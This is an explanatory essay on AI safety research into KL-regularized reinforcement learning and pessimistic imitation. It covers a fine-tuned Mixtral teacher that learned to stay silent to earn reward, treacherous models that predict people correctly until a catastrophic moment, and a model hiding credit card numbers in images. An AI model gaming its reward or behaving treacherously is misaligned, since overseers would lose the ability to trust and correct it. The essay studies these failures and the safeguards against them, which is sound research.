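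GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the 20-nat teacher better than the original model in 11.3 percent of comparisons, and the 10-nat teacher better in 15.3 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo is now old, but a judge doesn't need to be strong to notice that a teacher says nothing.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the silence did not come from the people Mixtral imitates. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a budget of 10 nats lets a policy always show a behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the fine-tuned teacher was more than 10 nats from the people while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

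This is a plausible guess, but nobody counted the conversations. The arithmetic also assumes a policy that is always silent, but the 10-nat teacher was sometimes not silent. For a policy that is silent in half its conversations, the same conclusion would require silence to be rarer than about one in two billion. Mixtral may also have learned the pattern from blank worksheets or broken transcripts, in which case the problem is the data rather than a Bayesian's reluctance to rule things out.

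The evidence is limited in other ways too. The experiment used one environment and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because it had not learned to earn enough reward. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor. The theorem concerns policies that are simple to describe because they maximize reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment does show that a policy can incur a KL penalty once, when it switches to a simple, unwanted behaviour, and then continue that behaviour with little further penalty. This may partly explain over-optimization at moderate divergences.

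Cohen, Hutter and colleagues published the conference version in July 2025, and no independent replication seems to have followed. The replies have mostly been informal. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that keeping an AI close to human behavior works only until we want it to do something people can't. For example, we might happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would take.

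Another reader compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens. But summarizing can't increase a divergence, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator on the full text is already within 10 nats on any summary. The extra penalty would only make a difference with a tighter limit or a better imitator.

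### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator ranks possible models of the people by posterior weight. The engineer chooses a small number α, and the imitator keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability any remaining model gives.

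Suppose two models of a driver remain plausible. One assigns a probability of 0.6 to slowing down, 0.4 to changing lane and 0 to speeding up, and the other assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These sum to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks the driver what to do. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and keep some probability of speeding up.

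If the true model of the people is among those it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger ratio, so for every policy

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖people)

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people, and a policy with finite divergence from the imitator never does anything the people would never do. The reward-seeking variants lose their influence because the true model gives their behaviour zero probability and the imitator uses the lowest probability among the kept models. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, the true model is never dropped from the kept models.

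Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent, with α set to 10^(−14). Over 32,768 steps, it asks for help about 487 times, or in roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client leaves.

The guarantee about how often the imitator asks is far weaker. They prove a limit on the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, so those probabilities must shrink over time. But the limit grows with the cube of 1/α, and α must be smaller than w. If the half-million models started with equal weights, the limit would be about 10^50, which would allow it to ask at every step for longer than any system will run.

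In 2021, commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post by michaelcohen, debated at length whether a much better limit is possible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried about treacherous models, which predict people correctly until a moment when an error would be catastrophic. The variants in the theorem are of this kind. If treacherous models each fail at a different moment, the imitator may need a separate query to catch each one. Christiano thought the true model might easily take 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one, in which case the imitator could need 2^100 queries.

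Cohen replied that a treacherous model has to compute both what people would do and when to betray them, so the true model ought to be simpler. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, for instance when it generates that part by running something else. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when the people being imitated never act randomly. With two possible actions, the imitator acts only if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than the total weight that treacherous models could have. Otherwise it asks a person what to do, and at first each answer eliminates nearly half of the remaining weight. Christiano accepted the rule for this case but still feared that treacherous models could outweigh the true one by a factor of 2^100 or more.

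The guarantee also requires the true model of the people to be on the imitator's list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

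*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a simpler rule, under which the agent acts alone when its situation resembles ones it has already asked about. Consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues, is closer to the pessimistic imitator. It draws an output from one of several models and is less likely to accept that output if some of the other models give it a low probability. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The procedure never returned such a picture, and with up to four draws allowed per prompt, it never abstained.

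Engineers can run consensus sampling today because it only requires sampling from each model and calculating probabilities. But it compares finished imitators, whereas the pessimistic imitator compares the hypotheses within a single imitator. If several open-minded imitators all assign some probability to the same simple behaviour, even the lowest of those probabilities is above zero, and an optimizer can still exploit it.

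### Where the doubt enters each reading

On the posterior reading, a prior can fairly represent uncertainty and still be unsafe to update on a reward. A weight of 2^(−100) on reward-seeking hardly affects the imitator's predictions and is reasonable given the uncertainty about what follows E. But at β = 0.01, tilting makes reward-seeking as likely as ordinary behaviour once its total reward is 0.69 higher. This update is correct, because if we condition on very high reward after E, the programs that switched to reward-seeking are the ones most likely to have produced it.

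In the worst-case reading, the adversary can cut the reward for this behaviour by at most the same 0.69. If the trusted people themselves were the reference policy, reward-seeking would have probability zero, and the adversary could cut its reward without limit. The imitator's uncertainty therefore weakens the protection against a behaviour that the trusted people would never show.

The pessimistic imitator combines Bayesian inference with worst-case protection. It uses Bayes's rule to determine which models of the people remain plausible, then takes the minimum over them to guard against the worst one. This worst case concerns what the people would do, whereas the robust set concerns what outputs are worth. Taking the minimum therefore doesn't correct a faulty reward, which can still push the policy toward the worst things the people occasionally do.

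*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies the pessimism to the reward instead and uses no KL penalty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows them to fall to −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could gain little and lose a lot by trying anything new. When its expected future reward drops below −1, a trusted mentor takes over.

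Their proof reverses the argument about reward-seeking variants. After a simple unprecedented event, an open-minded prior must also leave some weight on programs in which every later reward is −L. If L is large enough, that weight makes the agent hand over control, so the agent is never the first to trigger the event. The required L doubles with each bit of the event's complexity, and so does the proven limit on how often the agent defers to its mentor for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also cannot be computed exactly, and it avoids beneficial novelty as well as dangerous novelty. It won't achieve an outcome that none of the mentors can achieve, even if the outcome has a simple description.
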